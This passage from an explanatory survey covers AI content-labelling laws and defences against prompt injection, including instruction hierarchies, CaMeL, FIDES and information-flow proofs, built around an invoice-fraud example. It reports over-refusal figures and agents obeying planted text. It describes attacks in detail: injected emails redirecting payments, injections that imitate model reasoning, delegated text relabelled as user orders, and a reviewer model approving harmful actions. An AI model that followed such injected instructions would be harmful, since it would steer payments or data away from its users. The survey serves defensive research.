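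The privacy concerns conflict with the security ones. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and needs an organisation to remove identifying details before publishing the footage. A signed record of device, time and place could endanger that person. Revocation checks can also compromise privacy. C2PA permits only a method in which the validator asks the certificate authority about a single certificate, so the authority can learn whose content somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer revocation lists, which a validator can download whole without revealing which certificate it is checking. C2PA forbids these lists, which is odd because it made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy.

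### The law on labelling

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Organisations must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

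The Act leaves the technical form open. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 specifies signed, time-stamped metadata combined with an imperceptible watermark. The code is voluntary, and a provider may try to show compliance in another way, but Article 50 applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. Adding a watermark makes sense because metadata is easily lost. However, the code also relies on signatures and time stamps, and Golaszewski and colleagues had found weaknesses in C2PA's use of both seven weeks earlier, so a file can carry the marks the code calls for and still mislead a validator.

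The code makes exceptions for free-form text and sets a threshold of 200 tokens. A chat answer pasted into an email has no file to hold metadata. Short passages also contain too few tokens for a watermark detector to count, as the 20-token sentence showed. The fraudster's one-line instruction to use a different bank account would be far below the threshold even if a chatbot had written it.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Susser and colleagues recount that a 2023 executive order told agencies to develop standards for watermarking, and that the next administration revoked it, leaving the states to continue the work. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The act does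 not cover text. A later amendment extends duties to large platforms from 2027 and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025 and cover text. They require visible labels in many settings as well as hidden ones in the file's metadata, and they give platforms more of the work than the European rules do. A platform must read the metadata of what its users upload and label the content as AI-generated if the metadata says it is. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Platforms can therefore label some files that have lost their metadata, although a platform's suspicion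 is much weaker evidence than a signature.

Rules of this kind also depend on cooperation between companies. Zhang and colleagues argue that provenance records and watermark checks require coordination between institutions that current arrangements do not provide. A platform can read a competitor's watermark only if the competitor shares a detector, but if anyone can query that detector, a forger can use it to test edits until the watermark is gone.

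## Training models to rank instructions by source, from 2022

A label on the fraudster's letter helps only if somebody inspects the letter. The line in the body of the email still goes into the assistant's buffer along with the user's request. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection in a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-3. Later that year Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed that short handwritten inputs could make a model drop the task its developer had set or reveal the developer's hidden instructions.

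The attacker in those cases was the user, typing into the application. Greshake and colleagues (2023) described a more worrying version, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or an email for someone else's assistant to retrieve. They showed that an attacker could use this text to take control of an application and the services it calls. The invoice fraud is an example, since the fraudster never talks to the assistant and the user may never open the email.

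### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) traced these attacks to the model's lack of privilege levels for instructions. They compared it to an operating system that runs every program with full access, whoever wrote it. They proposed ranking messages by type, with the system message first, then the user's message, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results last. They proposed that a model follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that don't. If it cannot continue without breaking a higher-ranked instruction, it should refuse.

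The training examples included both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them across the system and user messages. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage tells the model to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", because those are the main verbs in the attacker's text.

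For web browsing, they trained another model to write injections that worked, put them into search results, and taught the first model to answer as though the injections weren't there. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, however innocent it looked.

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a copy trained only on ordinary tasks. Resistance to attacks improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a browser. Stating the ranking in the system message without training the model on it worked much less well. The training also caused some over-refusal, meaning that the model turned down harmless requests. This happened more often when users asked innocent questions about its system message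 or wrote innocent requests in the style of an attack. These numbers are now dated, but OpenAI still trains its models on a ranking of this kind.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, write the ranking as a formula. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and work down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

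Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message allows payments of up to €1,000, the user says "pay the invoice" without giving an account number, and the email, which ranks lowest, says to use the account ending in 9127. Paying €450 to that account satisfies all three. Because nothing conflicts, an assistant that applied the formula literally would obey the fraudster.

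The blanket rule from 2024 closes this gap because it gives instructions in tool results no authority. But a ranking of instructions doesn't cover claims of fact, so the fraudster can reword his line as a statement that the supplier's account now ends in 9127.

### Separating instructions from data

StruQ, published in 2024 by Chen and colleagues, distinguishes only between the task and the data it works on. The harness puts each in its own slot, set off by reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the data in case an attacker typed them there. The model then trains on examples with planted instructions until it answers only what is in the task slot. Wallace and colleagues point out that StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data slot, while their own method teaches it to follow some lower-ranked instructions and not others. Ignoring them all suits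 a program that only summarises documents, but would not work for a chat assistant, which has to follow its users' instructions.

SecAlign, from an overlapping team, changes the training signal by showing the model two answers to the same poisoned input, one that does the real task and one that follows the injected instruction, and training it to prefer the first. Spotlighting, proposed at Microsoft in 2024, needs no training. The harness alters the untrusted text, for instance by putting an unusual character between all the words, and the system message tells the model not to follow instructions in text of this form. Hines and colleagues reported that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2% on attacks not designed to get around spotlighting.

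### Published orders of authority

AI companies now publish the ranking their models are supposed to follow. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The developer is the company that builds a product on top of the model. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, adds a root level at the top for rules that no developer or user can override. Under the Spec, tool results have no authority by default, but a user can give a file some of their own authority by writing "follow the instructions in the attached file".

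Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict, and users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. Claude should treat documents, search results and tool results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that the email contains them, then decide what to do based on what its principals want.

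That is better guidance for the invoice than "ignore it", because an assistant that takes note of a request to change bank accounts has a reason to tell the user about it.

The two documents handle messages from other agents differently. OpenAI's ranking attaches authority to the role a message arrives under, so another agent's answer has no authority if it comes back as a tool result, but has the user's authority if the harness presents it as a user message. Anthropic's constitution covers the case directly: a Claude model that hands out work to others acts as their operator or user, and treats whatever they send back as information rather than instructions. In both schemes, an agent can legitimately receive orders from another agent, which matters if an attacker has influenced the agent giving the orders.

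### How well the ranking holds in 2026

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. All three work at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In some of the conflicts, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In the others, the user's request is harmless and a tool result contains the unwanted instruction. On average, models upheld the system message against the user 84.6% of the time and the user's request against the tool result 69.6% of the time. The averages conceal very large differences between models:

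| Model | System message upheld against user | User's request upheld against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Grok 4.20 was good at one half of the hierarchy and poor at the other. Its resistance to injections also depended heavily on the wording of the system message. It resisted 31.0% of them when the system message had no warning about tool results, and 88.9% when it had a detailed warning. The same warning barely helped Qwen 3 235B, which stayed between 5% and 6%.

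In the category closest to a swapped account number, the model may use a tool but not with the values the injection supplies. Models resisted 76.7% of those attempts, but only 45.4% of injections that told them to misreport what a tool result contained. Misreporting could also matter for payments, because if an employee approves each payment based on the assistant's summary, an email that can change the summary can also get the payment approved.

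Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score, but the benchmark generates its attacks from templates and never adapts them to the model under test. Some tests also count a refusal as a pass.

An earlier test counted wrongful refusals as well as leaks. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, told models to reveal a secret only to users who gave the right password. GPT-4o never leaked anything to a user without the password, so a score that counted only leaks would have rated it as perfect, but it failed to give the secret to about 17% of the users who had the password. That failure rate rose to 62% when the researchers wrapped the requests in a standard jailbreak text, which is meant to make a model break its rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the secret or the password in about 60% of the requests that lacked the password. Much better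 models have since replaced both.

A benchmark of this kind can't show why a model followed one instruction over another. A system message comes first, arrives in a special role and usually reads like a policy, and the model might be responding to any of these. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the three by keeping the wording fixed and changing only how it reached the model. The conflicting instructions are harmless, such as five different rules for capitalising the field names in a file. They ran 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies by program.

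When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that preference weakened or reversed. If an operator's policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with later text, every Qwen model followed the later text in most cases. gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases, at least when it took an action.

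In tasks where a model calls a tool or writes a file, Laddha and colleagues found that models followed the operator's policy over a conflicting instruction less often when it was in the privileged system message than when it was a labelled line in an ordinary user message. The gap appeared in every model tested and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned or hedged a conflict between two instructions, so a user would rarely learn that there had been one.

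The largest of these models has 122 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems. But it fits with Edelman and colleagues' finding, from work on forged user messages, that models often use the role markers less than their designers intended.

### Attackers that adapt

Fixed attacks give an incomplete picture of security because a real attacker can study a defence before choosing how to attack it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The defences included spotlighting, StruQ, a successor to SecAlign and several filters that scan incoming text for injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences,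 although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Developers have responded by building their own adaptive attackers and training models against them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that targets the company's browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection, tests it in a simulator, and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

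IH-Challenge, the dataset that Guo and colleagues built, applies the same idea to the ranking itself. Its tasks are deliberately easy, such as answering in valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure reflects mishandled conflicting instructions rather than a hard problem. A short program grades each answer, so grading doesn't depend on another model's judgement. An attacker model without safety training gets a limited number of tries against the current version of the model being trained, which then trains on the resulting attack. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as answering a question about a password that the system message says is not confidential, and refusing them counts as a failure.

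Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. OpenAI announced these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which slightly overstates them. Scores on science and mathematics held up, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

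OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red learned by playing against a group of defending models that trained at the same time. It received a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders received one for resisting injections and finishing their original task. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

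In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order new stock to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user would. This figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, against the attacker the model trained on. The invoice fraud is an indirect injection, and for several indirect benchmarks OpenAI says only that accuracy is above 97%, so the model could fail up to 3% of the time. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack in which the injection imitates the model's own reasoning. This attack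 still succeeds up to 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, down from more than 95% against GPT-5.1.

### When the harness assigns the wrong role

All this training assumes that the harness assigns each piece of text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that popular coding agents don't always do this. When a main agent delegates a task to a second agent, the harness starts a new conversation and presents the task there as a user message. Saved goals and scheduled tasks can also return as user messages. If the text came from a file that an attacker wrote, it moves from the lowest rank to the user's rank, and nothing in the new conversation shows where it came from.

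He and colleagues tested six harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 13 harmful goals such as leaking credentials or deleting a database. The agents mostly resisted the malicious text while it remained a tool result. Three known injection techniques, each allowed ten attempts, achieved none of the 13 goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Once the harness had refiled the text as a user message, all 13 goals succeeded on all six harnesses. The success rate per attempt ranged from about 32% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex, mostly because the main agent didn't always delegate to a second agent. When the second agent did receive the text as a user message, it carried it out about 97% of the time.

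Three of the harnesses also have a separate model that reviews risky actions before they run. These reviewers failed for the same reason. In one case, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, but the reviewer inferred approval from the role given to the relabelled message.

Here the models read the role markers correctly but the markers were wrong, whereas the models misread correct markers in the forged messages that Edelman and colleagues studied. Better training on the hierarchy would therefore not help, and might make things worse, since a model that gives more weight to the user's rank will also follow mislabelled text more readily.

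In the invoice case, the assistant might read the email and ask a finance agent to "pay €450 to the account ending in 9127". The finance agent receives this as a clear order from its user. The fault, as He and colleagues define it, is that text arrives at a higher level than the one at which it first entered the system, where tool is the lowest level, user is next and system is the highest. Biba's minimum rule would prevent this by marking the order as no more trustworthy than the email. The harness would then have to pass on the user's own words, "pay the invoice", separately, or the finance agent would have no task it could act on.

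### Low failure rates and guarantees

The argument that a learned ranking guarantees nothing, even if the harness gets every role right, appeared earlier in David C's warning and in the theorem of Pant and colleagues. GPT-Red adds empirical evidence for it. Earlier attackers had broken GPT-5.1 in 13% of those test scenarios, and GPT-Red, a better attacker, broke the same model in 84%. A measured failure rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and nobody can test a model against attackers that don't exist yet.

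OpenAI doesn't dispute this. It calls resistance to injection a "hard, open problem" and treats the hierarchy as one of several layers of defence. In the post about its browser agent, OpenAI compares injection to online scams, says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and acknowledges that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The company aims to make attacks require more resources. It argues that it can stay ahead of outsiders because it has more computing power and can see its models' hidden reasoning. It also advises users to give agents narrow tasks, keep them logged out of accounts they don't need, and check confirmation requests carefully.

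The reply is a good one for small, frequent losses. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 differently worded emails, each trying to redirect a €450 payment. If 3% work, he makes €13,500. If 0.05% work, he can expect €225, which may not be worth the trouble. The same improvement is much less comforting for a single payment of €5 million, because months of work on one email could be worthwhile for the fraudster.

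The comparison with scams also understates the problem in one respect. A trick that fools one accountant will often fail on the next, but every customer of an AI product may be using the same model. An attacker can buy access, rehearse until something works, and then send it to everyone, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one. Failures may therefore come all at once, and the average failure rate is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. Monitoring helps because the developer can train the model against a new attack after noticing it, but by then the first victims have already been harmed.

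A guarantee has to come from something other than the model's judgement. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), for example, the agent writes its actions as a program, and a type checker rejects the program before it runs if it breaks the developer's policy. If the policy allowed payments only to accounts already on file, the €450 could not go to the account ending in 9127, even if the email fooled the model.

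## Enforcing authority outside the model, from 2023

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, published seven months after he named prompt injection, Willison (2023) proposed a design that doesn't rely on a model to tell instructions from data. It uses two large language models (LLMs) and ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model has the tools and takes requests from the user, but never reads emails or web pages. The quarantined model reads them but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment.

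The controller passes content between the two models by name. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never receives any of the email's text, so no instruction in the email can reach it. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

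Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out a more basic flaw. In the invoice case, the privileged model would plan to pay whatever account the quarantined model found in the email. The fraudster's line gets the quarantined model to return the account ending in 9127, and the controller pays it without any change to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the problem in a formal model, where the split stops an injection from adding a tool call but not from changing a value that a planned call uses.

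The f-secure system, short for "flow-secure", relaxes the separation a little. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, let the planning model work one step at a time and read the results of earlier steps if those steps used only trusted data. The planner writes each step in a fixed format and refers to data by name, and a security monitor does not load anything from an untrusted source. They prove that an attacker cannot influence which steps the system takes, a property they call execution trace non-compromise. This also covers delayed attacks, such as text in a report that takes effect only when the agent is about to delete a file. But the attacker can still influence the data that the steps process, such as an account number.

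### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled this remaining problem in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it extends his pattern. The privileged model receives only the user's request and turns it into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, ordinary software that executes a program line by line, then runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.

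The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, which applies Biba's minimum rule to individual variables instead of a whole conversation. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, the interpreter passes each proposed tool call, its arguments and their tags to a policy just before the call runs. The policy is a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny".

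If the user writes "pay the supplier's €450 invoice", the plan might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email()
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account to pay", email)
make_payment(amount=450, account=account)
```

Assume that the company's payment policy accepts an account number only from the user or from the company's list of suppliers.

| Line | What happens | Label on the account number |
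|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the email and tags all of it as coming from an outside sender. | Untrusted, as part of the email |
| 2 | The quarantined model believes the fraudster's line and returns the account ending in 9127. | Untrusted, derived from the email |
| 3 | The policy compares the label with the permitted sources before any money moves. | Untrusted, so the policy denies the payment |

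The amount passes the check because the privileged model copied 450 from the user's request. The fraudster can't get the account past the check by writing "this account is verified" in the email, because the interpreter sets the tags and the email's wording doesn't affect them.

The policy would also have denied a payment to the genuine account ending in 4403 if the quarantined model had taken that number from the email, because a label records a value's source, not whether the value is true. A better plan would take the account number from the supplier list instead of the email, which would give the number a trusted label. That works for regular suppliers, but not for new ones or for a supplier who really has changed banks. In those cases the number needs an endorsement, for example from the user or from a trusted function that verifies the supplier's signature on the attached invoice.

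The protection is only as good as the policy. If the company's policy had checked only the amount, the interpreter would have labelled the account correctly and still paid the fraudster. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies, and Willison says anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes ways to use the system in companies and points out that it works even with a model whose internals the company cannot access. The paper criticises the choice of Python, because features such as its error handling make programs harder to secure, and recommends a language designed for the purpose.

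### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan before any model reads the email. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as ordinary agents do. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the integrity labels follow Biba's rule, and only people on both lists may read the result. If the user and her accountant may read the company's bank details, and the user and the supplier may read the email, only the user may read a note that quotes both.

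Once an ordinary agent with such labels has read the email, it can no longer make payments, a difficulty Biba knew about. To avoid this, FIDES compares the label of each part of a tool result with the label of the conversation so far. If a part would lower the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might therefore see the date of the supplier's email, but a name such as "email_0.body" in place of its text.

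The planner can pass this variable to a tool without reading its contents. The decision to call the tool then counts as trusted because no untrusted text influenced it, but the argument keeps its untrusted label. A policy for messages can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the body. A policy for payments would require a trusted account number, so the transfer to the account ending in 9127 would fail here too.

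Sometimes the planner needs the contents of a variable. It can inspect the variable, which lowers the conversation's label from then on, or it can ask an isolated model a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. FIDES can also restrict the form of the answer and record that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy may allow a short answer where it would block free text, because one bit cannot contain an injected instruction.

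For the invoice, the isolated model might have to choose from the 32 accounts on the supplier list. Since log₂ 32 = 5, the fraudster controls at most five bits. He could send the €450 to the wrong supplier, but he couldn't name his own account. The obvious weakness of this measure is that it counts how much text gets through, and harm doesn't depend on length. Answering "Has the supplier delivered the goods?" takes only one bit, but a dishonest supplier may need only a false yes.

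### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Most researchers test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. Each test plants an attacker's text in data that the agent will read while it works on a user task. Small programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's, so no model has to judge the result.

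Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o against an attack in which the injected text names the agent's actual tools. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let through 21, about as many as a defence that prompts the model to discard unneeded tools before it starts. No injection succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, or against the ordinary agent once it had its own labels and checks. The security therefore comes from the checks, which also make the agent less useful. The hidden variables are meant to recover some of that usefulness.

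The perfect score is partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so every attack arrived through a channel already labelled untrusted. A company has to guess which of its data sources an attacker can reach.

The price shows in the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
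|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent scores about 84% without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES with checks scores about 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point gain over the ordinary agent when both have checks. That comparison is fair, but somebody deciding whether to install FIDES would compare it with their current agent, which has no checks and scores 34 points higher.

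Part of the loss came from the model. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and having to use them lowered its score by almost 24 points even without any checks. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better. It raised FIDES from 41% to 68% in the travel environment and doubled the average lead over the checked ordinary agent to 16 points. Current models should do better still. The rest of the loss is harder to remove, because in 44% of the banking tasks the right actions depend on the content of the data. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

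*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the most recent figures for CaMeL, from rerunning it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. In the runs with attacks, 1 of 240 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 231 with them. The results were similar with MiMo-v2.5. The checks lowered its completion rate from 70.8% to 37.5% and reduced successful attacks from 4 in 382 runs to none in 357.

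I think the policy checks are more valuable than these numbers suggest, even though they halve CaMeL's usefulness and stop only a handful of attacks in the benchmark. AgentDojo's injections are typically meant to make the agent take extra actions, and CaMeL already prevents those by writing the plan before it reads anything. The invoice fraudster instead changes one value in a payment that the user wants, and only the policy check can stop him.

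The extra model also adds to the running cost, but the quarantined model can be small and cheap because reading an account number out of an email is easier than writing a plan. It could run on the user's own computer, in which case the company providing the large model would see the request but none of the emails.

### Non-interference

Benchmarks can show only that particular attacks failed. Researchers who want a guarantee usually start from non-interference, a property from the theory of information flow. A system has it, with respect to integrity, if changing the untrusted inputs can never change the trusted outputs. Write x ≈ y when two sets of inputs agree in everything trusted, and use the same sign for outputs. A program P is non-interfering if, for all inputs x and y,

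x ≈ y implies P(x) ≈ P(y).

The version for secrets replaces "trusted" with "public" and requires that changing a secret never changes what the public sees. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the definition compares the probabilities of their outputs.

In the invoice case, this means comparing two runs of the assistant with the same request and supplier list. The email names the account ending in 4403 in the first run and the one ending in 9127 in the second. If payment orders count as trusted, both runs must produce the same order. An assistant that takes the account from the supplier list can meet this condition, but one that copies it from the email fails. An assistant also fails if it flags the second email as suspicious and withholds the payment, because the email still changed its output. Full non-interference is therefore stricter than most users would want.

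Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property, called explicit secrecy, for a planning loop with label tracking, the kind FIDES uses. The property treats the agent's sequence of steps as fixed. If two data stores agree in everything public, they must still agree in everything public after the same steps are applied to both. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public place, but an observer may still learn something from which steps the agent chose. Preventing that would require barring the agent from writing anything public after it has used a tool that might read a secret, which Costa and colleagues judge too restrictive to be practical.

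CaMeL was published without a comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks by studying its interpreter. One is the implicit flow that Denning described. CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program changes the variable. If a program changes a flag only when a secret bank balance is low, an unchanged flag keeps its public label and reveals that the balance is high.

The other leak is in the loop that restarts a plan after an error. This loop is ordinary Python outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so every attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact, and nothing stops an attacker from collecting many of them. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, so they would reveal a balance below a million euros to the nearest euro.

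Garby and colleagues responded with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Both values and the conversation with the model carry labels. A program can copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can write the dual-LLM pattern in a few lines instead of having it built in. They proved that every program in the language, including those the model writes while the agent is running, satisfies a form of non-interference, and checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

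Their theorem makes one concession, which is that a secret may affect whether a program finishes. They also bound how much this can reveal. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in ways the observer shouldn't see, and let n₁ and n₂ be their probabilities of never finishing. Then the distance between the two distributions of visible results is at most

(n₁ + n₂) / 2,

measured in the same way as the TV in Pant and colleagues' theorem. If both runs finish 99% of the time, the distance is at most 0.01. If both always finish, it is zero.

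Their test agent, Randori, runs its retry loop inside the language, so an error message caused by untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. That would normally stop the agent from using the error to repair its plan. Randori avoids this problem by first practising on an artificial copy of the world, where all the data is trusted, and then running the finished plan on the real one. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

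That completion rate is twice CaMeL's with its checks on, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and the model that writes its plan is allowed to mark untrusted values as endorsed. Without that permission, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points. The result is still encouraging, since both models did better than CaMeL's 37.5% even without endorsements.

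The proof also doesn't prevent the invoice fraud if the plan includes an endorsement. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can never expose a secret, and Randori's model writes its endorsements before it reads anything untrusted, so an attacker can't ask for one. But they acknowledge that some requests need an endorsement, such as when a user wants the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send the friend $50. "Pay the account given in the email" would need one too. The plan would endorse the account number, and the fraudster would get the €450 even though the theorem held.

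### What the labels leave open

An attacker can do damage without causing any forbidden action. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the isolated model to produce an empty summary. The attacker did not influence the planner's decision to send a summary, so a policy that permits untrusted message text lets the empty one go out. The fraudster might also write that the customer has already paid, or that the supplier has cancelled the invoice. If the isolated model accepts the claim, the assistant reports it to the user and makes no payment. The policies don't apply because they cover tool calls and the assistant makes none.

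Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user says "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", the steps depend on the supplier's email. Zhou and colleagues handle such tasks by letting the agent's program call the model again with what it has found so far. Their type checker allows the new call only permissions that the old one had, and they report that agents built this way complete more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL does. Text from the email can again influence what the agent does, but only within those permissions.

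Information can leak through control flow even when the tags are perfect. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a plan chooses between two public messages. The label check passes either one, but the recipient can still learn something from which message arrives. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, found a version of this leak that needs no prompt injection. They asked an agent to tidy up a list that mixed real private records with invented ones. The agent revealed which records were real by refusing to delete them.

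In a test with real Gmail and Notion connections, this trick exposed 34.7% of the private items when the only defence was a model checking for privacy violations. The figure fell to zero with FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data. FlowSeal works outside the agent's conversation, but its guarantee still depends partly on an isolated model that judges whether a text reveals a protected record.

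Many systems ask the user when a check fails, and users get tired of being asked. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025, when he was jet-lagged.

Labels at least let a system ask the user better questions. Instead of "Allow this payment?", it can show her "This account number comes from the body of an email and differs from the one you paid last month", which gives her a reason to telephone the supplier. A system with accurate labels can also skip the question for payments to accounts on file, so that questions are rare enough for her to read. However, FIDES failed to complete nearly half the banking tasks because of blocks and mistakes, and if every block became a question, she would soon stop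 reading them.

### Checking the tool call itself

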